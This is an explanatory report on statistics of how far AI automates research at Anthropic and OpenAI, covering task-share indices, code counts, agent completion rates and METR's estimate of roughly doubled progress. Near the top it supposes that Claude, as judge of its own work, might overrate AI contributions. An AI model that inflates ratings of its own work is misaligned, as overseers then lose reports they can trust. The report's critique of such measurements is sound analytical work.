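Claude does the work, collects the evidence about it and rates it. A model might overrate work done by AI. The evidence could mislead even a fair judge, because an agent leaves a complete log of what it did, while a researcher's crucial idea may go unrecorded. Anthropic's interests could also affect how it designs the index, but it is hard to tell in which direction, because a high figure might both impress investors and alarm regulators.

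Anthropic replies by comparing Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude and staff members gave the same task exactly the same level in 59% of cases, while pairs of staff members did so in only 35%. Agreement to within one level was 97%.

This pattern could arise because Claude rates tasks more accurately than staff do. Suppose Claude always finds the right level, while each staff member finds it 59% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that nobody else makes. Two staff members would then agree 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), as Anthropic found. Other explanations also fit. Staff and Claude might share a mistake, such as giving AI too much credit when its reports are well written, and their agreement would not reveal it.

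Some of the agreement may also be luck. When most tasks belong to two neighbouring levels, people who guess will often agree. Suppose 26% of tasks are at level 4, 65% at level 3 and 9% at level 2, which is consistent with the August results. Two raters who assigned levels at random in those proportions would choose the same level 50% of the time and be within one level of each other 95% of the time. The observed rates, 59% and 97%, are only 9 and 2 percentage points higher.

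This comparison is probably too harsh, because pairs of staff agreed less than 50% of the time and so must have spread their ratings more widely. If they had used three levels equally often, Claude would have matched them by chance in only a third of cases, and 59% would be well above that. A table showing how often staff chose each level when Claude chose level 3 and when it chose level 4 would show whether Claude did better than chance.

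The 97% is also less useful than it looks because the headline share depends entirely on the border between levels 3 and 4, where an error of one level is enough to change it. Suppose 20% of the work really belongs at level 4, and the judge puts one task in ten on the wrong side of the border. It correctly places 18% of the work at level 4 and wrongly adds 8%, for a total of 26%. The errors don't cancel out because there is far more work below the border than above it.

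The share of tasks rated level 4 in February was under 1%, which is somewhat reassuring. If the same judge produced that result, it cannot have been mistakenly rating a tenth of all tasks level 4, because the share would then have been close to 10%. The error rate could still have risen since, because a task on which AI does nearly everything is harder to classify than one on which it barely helps.

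Staff ratings are a weak standard for testing Claude's. Staff disagree with each other about two thirds of the time, and METR (2026) notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from people about their own use of AI. In a better test, several people who know the task would look at the same evidence and agree on a level before seeing Claude's rating. A model from another company could also rate the same sample to show whether Claude favours itself.

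Outsiders may be able to run such checks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures such as this one. They may not be allowed to publish much, however. METR's assessment in November drew on Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

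The judge will also change. If Anthropic replaces it with a newer Claude model that gives higher ratings, the index will rise even if nobody works differently. A statistical office would have both models rate the same evidence and would publish the difference. Otherwise, readers could mistake the change of judge for a change in research, much as they could have misread the 2023 US business survey when companies revised their reporting.

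### Counts, hours or cost

A perfect set of ratings would still not determine the task share, because the share also depends on how much each task counts. The invented team below does three kinds of work in a month:

| Kind of task | Automation level | Times done | Staff hours | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing small bugs | 4 | 70 | 30 | $3,000 |
| Analysing results | 3 | 20 | 40 | $8,000 |
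| Choosing experiments | 2 | 10 | 30 | $9,000 |
| **Share at level 4** | | **70%** | **30%** | **15%** |

If each kind of task counts once, the share is 33%. All four calculations use the same ratings, so a developer could truthfully report a share as low as 15% or as high as 70%.

Press reports don't make clear how the work was weighted to produce Anthropic's 26%. EconoTimes, for example, describes the 26% as a share of the measured work and the 90% as a share of the tasks. The 26% would be about 98 categories if each of the 378 detailed categories counted equally, or about 3,900 tasks if each of the 15,000 tasks did. These are different quantities because some categories surely contain many more tasks than others.

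A count of categories depends on how finely the list is divided. If Anthropic split "debugging" into five categories, debugging would count five times as much. Epoch AI deliberately made finer distinctions among tasks that need taste, so a simple count of its tasks would probably give those that need taste more weight than their share of a researcher's time.

Counting individual tasks avoids this, but the tasks come from written records. An afternoon of bug fixes can leave many more messages than a week spent thinking about what to train next, so a count would tend to overrepresent coding, which is also where agents do the most.

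Hours are a better choice for a statistical office, because full-time equivalents already measure working time. Cost would give more weight to the work of senior researchers, whose decisions may matter more to the company. Other weights are possible. In its January report on how customers use Claude across the economy, Anthropic (2026) weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them and how important they are within a job.

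However, if the weights are hours from current timesheets, a task counts for less the more time AI saves on it. Suppose a team spends 80 of its 100 hours on coding, at level 4, and 20 on review, at level 2. The share of hours at level 4 is 80%. The agents then get faster, so coding takes only 20 hours of staff time, and the team spends the other 80 on review. The share falls to 20%, although neither task has become less automated.

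The simplest remedy is to keep the original weights. Coding then counts for 80% in both periods, and the share stays at 80%. A statistical office could publish the share under both the old and the new weights. The gap between the two figures would show how much of the change came from people moving to different work, which in this example would be all of it.

An office could instead weight tasks by the hours people would need to do them without AI. This would keep the weight of coding high, but someone would have to estimate those hours, and the estimates would become less reliable as fewer people remembered how long the work used to take. Extra work that takes little effort with AI, such as the interactive dashboard, would also get too much weight.

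### A frozen list and new kinds of work

Anthropic's task list is frozen, like the fixed basket of goods used to measure inflation. If Anthropic also keeps the weights fixed, the index will not change simply because staff take up different work.

A task list from July 2026 leaves out any work that people invented later, just as a basket of goods from 1990 leaves out smartphones. Such work is already appearing at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees turning to "meta-work", which means building tools to see what their agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

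The July list probably includes some of this, but not the forms it will take in a year. Suppose the list covers 100 hours of work, 26 of them at level 4, and the staff then add 25 hours of a new kind of checking at level 2. On the frozen list, the level 4 share is still 26%. On a complete list, it would be 26 of 125 hours, or 21%. If AI later took over everything on the frozen list, the index would show 100% while people might still be working full time on the checking.

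A frozen list of tasks can show how far AI has taken over the research that people and agents did in July 2026, which is a meaningful question with a stable answer. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considers the "fraction of work done by AIs" a fairly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. That is too harsh on a frozen list, but the objection is much stronger if someone uses the figure as the share of research that AI does today.

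Tasks can also disappear. When a shop stops selling a product, the price collector looks for a similar one, but nobody can do this for a memo that agents have made unnecessary. If Anthropic kept the memo at its last rating, the memo would hold the index down permanently, and if Anthropic removed it, the list would no longer be frozen. Anthropic could reasonably report vanished tasks separately, with the reason each one vanished.

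Statistical offices regularly replace ageing baskets. They price the old and new baskets in the same month, then attach the new series to the old. This works for prices because a price index has no upper limit, but a share can't exceed 100%. Suppose the old task list gives 70% in a month when a new list gives 40%, and the new list's share then rises to 60%. Attaching the series would give 70 × 60 ÷ 40, or 105%. It would be better to publish the two shares separately and keep rating the old list for a year or two.

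### Where the February figure comes from

The most striking result of the index is the rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but the February figure is much less reliable than the August one. Epoch AI published the scale in June and Anthropic took the tasks from July records, so Anthropic must have worked out the February figure afterwards. IT之家 reports the figure but doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated it. The two obvious possibilities are that Claude rated the July tasks using evidence from February's records, or that staff tried to remember how they had worked half a year earlier.

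Either way, the choice of list probably exaggerates the rise. The July list includes work that agents had made easy and that people had taken up over the preceding months. A list from February would have contained more of the work people did before these agents arrived and fewer of the tasks on which AI had improved most. METR's distinction between old and new tasks also applies, since AI helps more with the tasks people choose once they have it.

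Old records could also make February look less automated than it was. If agents' logs from the winter are incomplete, or if staff didn't record which parts of their work AI had done, Claude would find little evidence of AI and might assign too low a level. Staff's memories would not be much more reliable, because people used to August's agents may underrate how much the weaker February agents did for them.

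The cut-off at level 4 adds to the uncertainty. The August shares imply an average level between about 3 and 3.3 if the steps between levels are treated as equal, which they may not be. The February average could have been almost anything up to 3. The average rose by at most about a quarter of a level if nearly all the work was already at level 3 in February, but by about two levels if most of it was at level 1. Both are compatible with a rise from under 1% to 26%. Publishing the share at every level for both months would show which is closer to the truth.

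People already use the index to make forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the February share was 1%, a straight line through the two shares reaches 100% around February 2028, while a curve that grows by the same percentage every month reaches it in early November 2026. If the February share was 10%, because the old records missed much of what AI did, the straight line doesn't reach 100% until about December 2028.

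## Counting AI-written code and completed assignments

Developers can also count research outputs, which takes less judgement than rating how people did the work. Their version control systems log who changed each line of code and when, and their AI agents leave records of what staff asked for. The code logs go back years, so a company can compare today with 2021 without relying on anyone's memory.

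### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives two figures for code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. As mentioned earlier, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

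The 80% covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It leaves out scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with these included. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative even for production code, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other software, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

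The eightfold rise also suggests that 80% is too low. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, a Claude share of exactly 80% would mean the engineer writes 160 lines by hand, more than before they had agents. Unless people write more code by hand than they used to, Claude's share must be at least 87.5%.

Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold increase as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. 2024 is the cleaner comparison, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. The figure also may not describe a "typical" engineer. Kwa reads it as an average over everyone who had merged any code in the previous twelve months, so a small group running many agents could account for most of the increase.

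A bigger problem for research statistics is that neither figure covers AI R&D specifically. Anthropic's codebase includes its products, and building products on finished models normally isn't R&D. Yet the 80% figure leaves out experimental scripts, which are among the most typical outputs of research. A statistical office would want separate figures for research code, including experimental scripts, and product code.

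### When AI writes everything and saves little

A code share can reach 100% while uplift stays modest, because people still do the rest of the work. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing 1,000 lines of code and the other 20 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. An agent then writes all the code, and the researcher checks it at 150 lines an hour. The same work takes 26.7 hours, 6.7 of them spent checking, so the uplift is 1.5. A faster agent would not raise it. If the researcher stopped checking, the uplift would be 2, which is the limit as long as the other work takes 20 hours.

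Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it when agents produced more code and human review became a bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot website. The existing checks had missed these bugs, so the result is a good reason to add an automated reviewer. It is much weaker evidence that people can stop reviewing, because it doesn't show how often Claude would miss bugs that people catch.

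Code also varies in value. Code that takes little effort to produce tends to be less valuable because people no longer need a strong reason to write it, though some of it is still useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's developer service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have done this work by hand, as with the dashboard in the invented project, so it did not save four years of labour. It also mostly helped customers rather than research.

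Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### What eight times the code implies

Kwa tried to work out how large an overstatement it is. The simplest version of the argument treats research as a product of code and other work:

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. If *a* was half and the amount of other work has not changed, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, the figure of about 2.8 mentioned earlier. Half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa, who considers it very uncertain. The uplift depends heavily on *a*. It would be 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time, and about 1.7 if it took a quarter.

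The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Surprisingly, changing it makes little difference:

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

With a low elasticity, researchers spend less of their time on code, because their other work is now holding them up. To merge eight times as much code in about a third of the time, they must have become 23 times as fast at it. With a high elasticity, they spend most of their week on code and need to be only about five times as fast to merge the same amount. The overall gain is about the same in both cases, because the larger speed-up applies to a smaller part of the week.

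If code were useless without a fixed amount of other work, as in the example with the reviewing researcher, nobody would have reason to write more than twice as much code as before. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold rise as evidence against such a strict limit. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing what share of their time researchers there now spend on code.

This argument treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024. If coding took half of working time, an uplift above 2 requires at least four times as much useful code, so the argument fails if more than half of today's lines are padding. There are several reasons to think many are.

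AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it (95% confidence interval). Adjusting by Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per contributor was already 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. It would be odd if AI had suddenly become three times as wordy. However, Kwa concedes that people who no longer read all the code may not notice when it becomes bloated.

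AI may also help less with more important code. Kwa considers a case in which the gain on high-stakes code is the cube root of the gain on low-stakes code. If the two kinds used to take equal time, an eightfold rise in code could consist of 13.6 times as much low-stakes code and 2.4 times as much high-stakes code. Weighting both kinds equally gives an uplift of 2.4, or 1.9 after the correction for wordiness.

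One of Kwa's colleagues at METR thinks a single number cannot support such a strong conclusion. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of the code left after correcting for that is nearly worthless, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold and the simple formula gives 1.6.

Finally, the model estimates the value of code from the time people spend on it, so it assumes they spend their time where it helps research most. They may instead write code with agents because it is easy and enjoyable. People who overestimate how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's trial did, would also put too much time into AI-assisted coding.

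Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Code per contributor was then 5.8 times the baseline, which gives an uplift of 2.4 under Kwa's simple formula. AI's help with work other than coding could explain part of the difference, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than its staff think. An uplift of about 2 fits the evidence on code fairly well, though the line counts alone cannot rule out 1.5.

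OpenAI's figures raise the same doubts. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets the charts in OpenAI's November report as showing about eight times as many lines of code per contributor but hardly any recent growth in experiments per researcher. If that reading is right, most of the extra code did not lead to more experiments. It may have made each experiment better or larger, or a shortage of compute may have limited the number of experiments. OpenAI had reported in September that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that its compute had also grown significantly. An office that counted lines of code but not experiments would miss the difference in their growth.

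### How often agents finish an assignment

Counting completed assignments avoids the problem of padding, because an agent gets no credit for writing more than it needs to. In November, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed staff-assigned research tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

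OpenAI's September report explains an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier examined the tasks researchers had given to coding agents for evidence of how each had turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and omitted chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI used an updated method for the later comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two reports' percentages don't form a single series.

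If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, excluding the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in research than in repairs, because a team can quickly see whether a crashed script runs again but may need weeks to find out that an analysis was wrong. The method therefore overrepresents work that is easy to check, which is also the work that agents tend to do best.

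The estimates of human time are another source of error. If the classifier estimates three hours for a task that would take a person one hour, the task is counted in the wrong group and probably raises that group's success rate. A new classifier that estimates times differently could change the trend even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI could check the estimates by timing people on a sample of the tasks.

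"Completed" can also mean either that an agent finished a task alone or that it finished with human help. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If agents finish, for example, 30 out of 100 such tasks alone and another 35 with help, their success rate is 65% if the assisted tasks count and 30% if they don't. Neither figure measures how much help people gave, since one intervention could be a ten-second correction or an hour of debugging. The minutes people spent helping would be a more useful measure of automation than the number of interventions.

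OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition includes human direction, so the announcement is compatible with agents often failing at one-day tasks when left alone.

Agents' success rates vary greatly by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. A company whose agents complete 50% of tasks overall may therefore have automated one part of its research almost completely and another part very little.

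Anthropic has reported a higher figure, with Claude succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by length, and another Claude model judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. We therefore can't tell which company has the better agents by comparing Anthropic's 76% with OpenAI's 46%.

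### Staff choose what to hand over

All these rates cover only the tasks that people gave to agents, so they don't measure the share of research that agents do. If a company has 1,000 tasks and gives 200 to agents, which complete 46% of them, agents have done 92 tasks, or 9% of the total. If it later gives them 800 of 1,000 tasks and they complete 40%, they have done 320, or 32%. The agents' share of the tasks has more than tripled even though their success rate has fallen.

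The mix of tasks also changes. People hand over what they expect an agent to manage, and they get better at judging this with practice. At the same time, better agents encourage them to try harder tasks. The table shows how both habits could affect the success rate for tasks of the same length, some of which are easy for agents and some hard:

| | Easy tasks out of 100 | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
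|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26 | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| October, same agents, easier tasks | 72 | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| October, better agents, same mix | 26 | 90% | 30% | 46% |
| October, better agents, harder tasks | 10 | 90% | 30% | 36% |

Both middle rows match OpenAI's result, although the agents improved in only one of them. In the last row, the agents improved just as much, but the success rate reflects only part of the gain.

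OpenAI warned about this when it published the figures, and The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The problem is serious because success rates vary widely between types of work. With rates of 79% for watching training runs and 25% for serving code, moving 43 of every 100 tasks from the latter to the former would raise the overall rate by 23 percentage points, as much as the whole increase from March to October. Agents' output on monitoring did grow notably between January and August, but OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would lower the success rate. Some of the increase almost certainly reflects better agents, but the published totals don't show how much.

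The choice of cases can reverse a result. Anthropic tested whether Claude could suggest a better next step than a researcher at 129 moments in real work sessions, all chosen because the researcher was about to take a detour. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Either result alone would be misleading, and a fair comparison would need moments drawn at random.

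To reduce the problem, a developer could use its existing records to calculate the success rate for each type of task, then weight the rates by the mix of tasks in March, as a statistical office would with a fixed basket of goods. It should also publish how many tasks people did without trying an agent, and have agents attempt a random sample of them. That would give a success rate for research tasks in general, instead of only the ones that seemed promising.

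Another option is to set the same task every time. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Because the task is fixed, the trend doesn't depend on which tasks people choose, but Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. METR (2026) adds that tests of this kind often differ from frontier research, where people have already optimised the code heavily.

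METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the pilot avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's earlier trials, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over having no AI. A statistical office could multiply a series of such gains to get a long-run index, but it would need many different tasks, because one optimisation problem with a clear target is far from typical of research.

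AI can also do worse on real assignments than tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Selection may account for part of the gap, since test writers make sure that each task has a solution, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody can fix. But badly described and impossible tasks are a normal part of research, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how long an agent can work on its own inside a company.

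### The same trouble with patents and papers

Economists faced these problems long before AI. R&D surveys count money and people, so researchers usually measured results with patents and scientific papers. A few patents protect enormously profitable drugs, while many never earn back their fees. Companies also choose what to patent and what to keep secret. A new legal strategy can double a company's patents without any more inventions, just as a change in how people delegate tasks can double an agent's success rate without the agent improving.

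Counting patents has one advantage over counting lines of code. Fewer worthless patents get through because an applicant has to pay for each one and persuade an examiner that the invention is new. Nothing similar limits the number of lines of code when an agent writes them for almost nothing and another copy of the same model reviews them.

Economists often weight a patent by how many later patents cite it, to allow for differences in value. A developer could similarly count only the lines still in use after six months, or give more weight to code on which many other programs depend. Either method would remove much of the padding from a count of production code. Both would work badly for experiments, because a script that runs only once may be very valuable if it shows that an expensive idea is wrong.

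## From the share of work to the speed of progress

Even an exact count of the work that AI does inside a company would not be enough to calculate how much faster the company's AI systems improve as a result. A statistician would also need to know how much time AI saves on each part of the work and how much research depends on things other than working time, above all compute.

### Amdahl's law

When an agent wrote all of a researcher's code, in the example above, output could at most double, because the other half of the week stayed the same. Amdahl's law gives this limit for any mixture of work:

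speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Moderate help with nearly all of the work can save more time than complete automation of a quarter of it. Suppose AI makes 26% of the work instant, the share that Anthropic rated level 4 in August. A 100-hour job then takes 74 hours, so it goes 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead makes 90% of the work three times as fast, the job takes 40 hours, 10 for the untouched part and 30 for the rest, so it goes 2.5 times as fast.

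Anthropic's index gives values for p but not for s. If 26% of the work is at level 4, 64% is at level 3 and AI doesn't speed up the remaining 10%, the same ratings fit very different gains:

| Level 3 work becomes | Level 4 work becomes | All work becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 3.8 times as fast |

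Equal rises in the share, which look the same on a chart, also have very unequal effects on speed. When the instant part of the work grows from 26% to 36%, the speed-up rises from 1.35 to 1.56, but when it grows from 89% to 99%, the speed-up rises from 9 to 100.

The formula works only if p is a share of the hours that people needed before they had AI. A share of code or a simple count of tasks would give the wrong answer. The formula also treats the mix of work as fixed, so it leaves out any gain from switching to tasks where AI helps more.

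### Adding compute

Researchers can think faster and still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists describe such a dependence with a production function, a formula for how much a given combination of inputs produces. A simple one for AI research is:

pace of progress = √(research labour × compute)

Research labour here includes help from AI, and both inputs are measured as multiples of their starting levels. If AI makes labour four times as effective and compute stays the same, progress is twice as fast. The speed-ups of 1.35 and 2.5 from the two cases above shrink to 1.16 and 1.58. Doubling compute without any automation also speeds up progress, by a factor of 1.41.

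The square root assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Researchers who are short of chips can then always make up for it with more thought, for instance by choosing experiments better or running them at smaller scale. If they can do this less easily, a more general formula applies:

pace of progress = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

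With compute fixed, it gives these results:

| Research labour | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 2 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 40 times as much | 6.3 times | 4.2 times | 1.95 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 16 times | 2 times |

The last column applies Amdahl's law again, with p set to one half. This is the hypothetical project that spent half its time waiting for experiments and so could never go more than twice as fast.

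In the first row, a fourfold rise in labour has a fairly similar effect in all three columns, so the elasticity is hard to estimate from measurements taken during a period of modest uplift. Those measurements can't establish whether full automation would bring a doubling, a sixteenfold rise or a rise with no fixed limit.

More labour also doesn't enlarge training runs, which are a separate source of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* works through each step from engineering to overall progress and estimates a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the relevant labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same compute), and algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of all progress.

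### How much uplift would double progress?

In a poll, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about four times. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the new model and its risks, Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which, taken literally, is about 40 times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about 5 times instead. It also mentions a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the requirement would be about 8 times.

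To get its figure, Redwood Research first assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which is close to the square root formula. A fourfold uplift then makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Next, it assumes that two thirds of all AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which keep growing at the same rate. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). Finally, it works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which would require algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast and therefore an uplift of 5.3.

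The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, doubling progress takes an uplift of only 3.7, and with 0.3 it takes 21. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, slightly below that range. With Redwood Research's preferred exponent, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. Part of the dispute is therefore about the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

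The two sides may also mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research lists four possible meanings. One is the fraction of work done by AI, which is hard to convert into a speed-up. The other three are multiples:

- In **serial labour acceleration**, AI is as useful to the company as having all its employees work X times as fast at everything, meetings and thinking included.
- In **parallel labour acceleration**, AI is as useful as having X times as many employees with the same mix of skills.
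- In **current work acceleration**, last week's work would have taken X times as long without AI.

Redwood Research's 5 refers to serial acceleration. Redwood's low-confidence guess for the serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55, far below the poll's 4. Staff who were thinking of last week's work could truthfully have answered 4 if they had spent much of the week on work they would never have done by hand. Parallel acceleration is also worth less than serial acceleration, because a company with four times as many people doesn't finish a project in a quarter of the time. If the benefit of extra people grows with the square root of their number, a serial uplift of 5.3 is equivalent to a parallel uplift of 28, which is not so far from 40.

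Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic's poll may mostly record general impressions, so 40 on the poll's scale could correspond to a much lower real uplift. If Anthropic meant the poll that way, Redwood wants it to say so, and to publish the question and how long people took to answer it. Anthropic also pointed out in the system card that any acceleration before Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, not from the one under assessment. Redwood rejects the argument Anthropic bases on this, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

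Later evidence favours the lower figure. By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. If doubling the speed of progress took ten times the uplift of April, Anthropic's researchers would have had to become about ten times more productive in four months. Code per contributor rose from 5.8 to 8 times its old level between the first and second quarters, which does not suggest an increase of that size.

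### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These estimates all start from researchers' productivity and infer the speed of progress from it. METR also worked backward, measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then asking why.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is the most detailed summary of METR's review of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public case for the estimate relies mainly on benchmarks.

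METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one number. A faster rise in the index means faster improvement, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main fit to Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
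| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Fit that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old pace, making roughly two years of progress in one. The range of estimates across methods reflects the uncertainty better than the confidence interval, which is valid only if the method is correct. The estimates at the lower end of that range show hardly any acceleration.

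The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. The unreleased models rule out a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise constant pace, but as Mowshowitz notes, someone who looks only at released models could reach that conclusion. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest of the unreleased models. Several well-informed people had expected much less, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

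A one-time jump and a steeper slope are easy to confuse in a short series. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 6, the index rises by 21 that year, or 1.4 times the normal pace, but the next year it rises by 15 again. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

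#### Why compute is not the main explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Growth at a constant rate was already raising scores in the earlier period, so it is part of the old slope. Compute could explain a steeper slope only if it had started to grow faster, which METR could check in Anthropic's own records.

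That leaves other explanations unrelated to automation. Davidson (2026) lists faster hiring and more compute for experiments in *Updates from METR report*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Progress may also have become easier for a time because somebody found a productive new method.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and the other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times.

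METR's conclusion also does not require AI to work alone. Researchers told METR of "signs of life", but AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

#### Did Anthropic only catch up?

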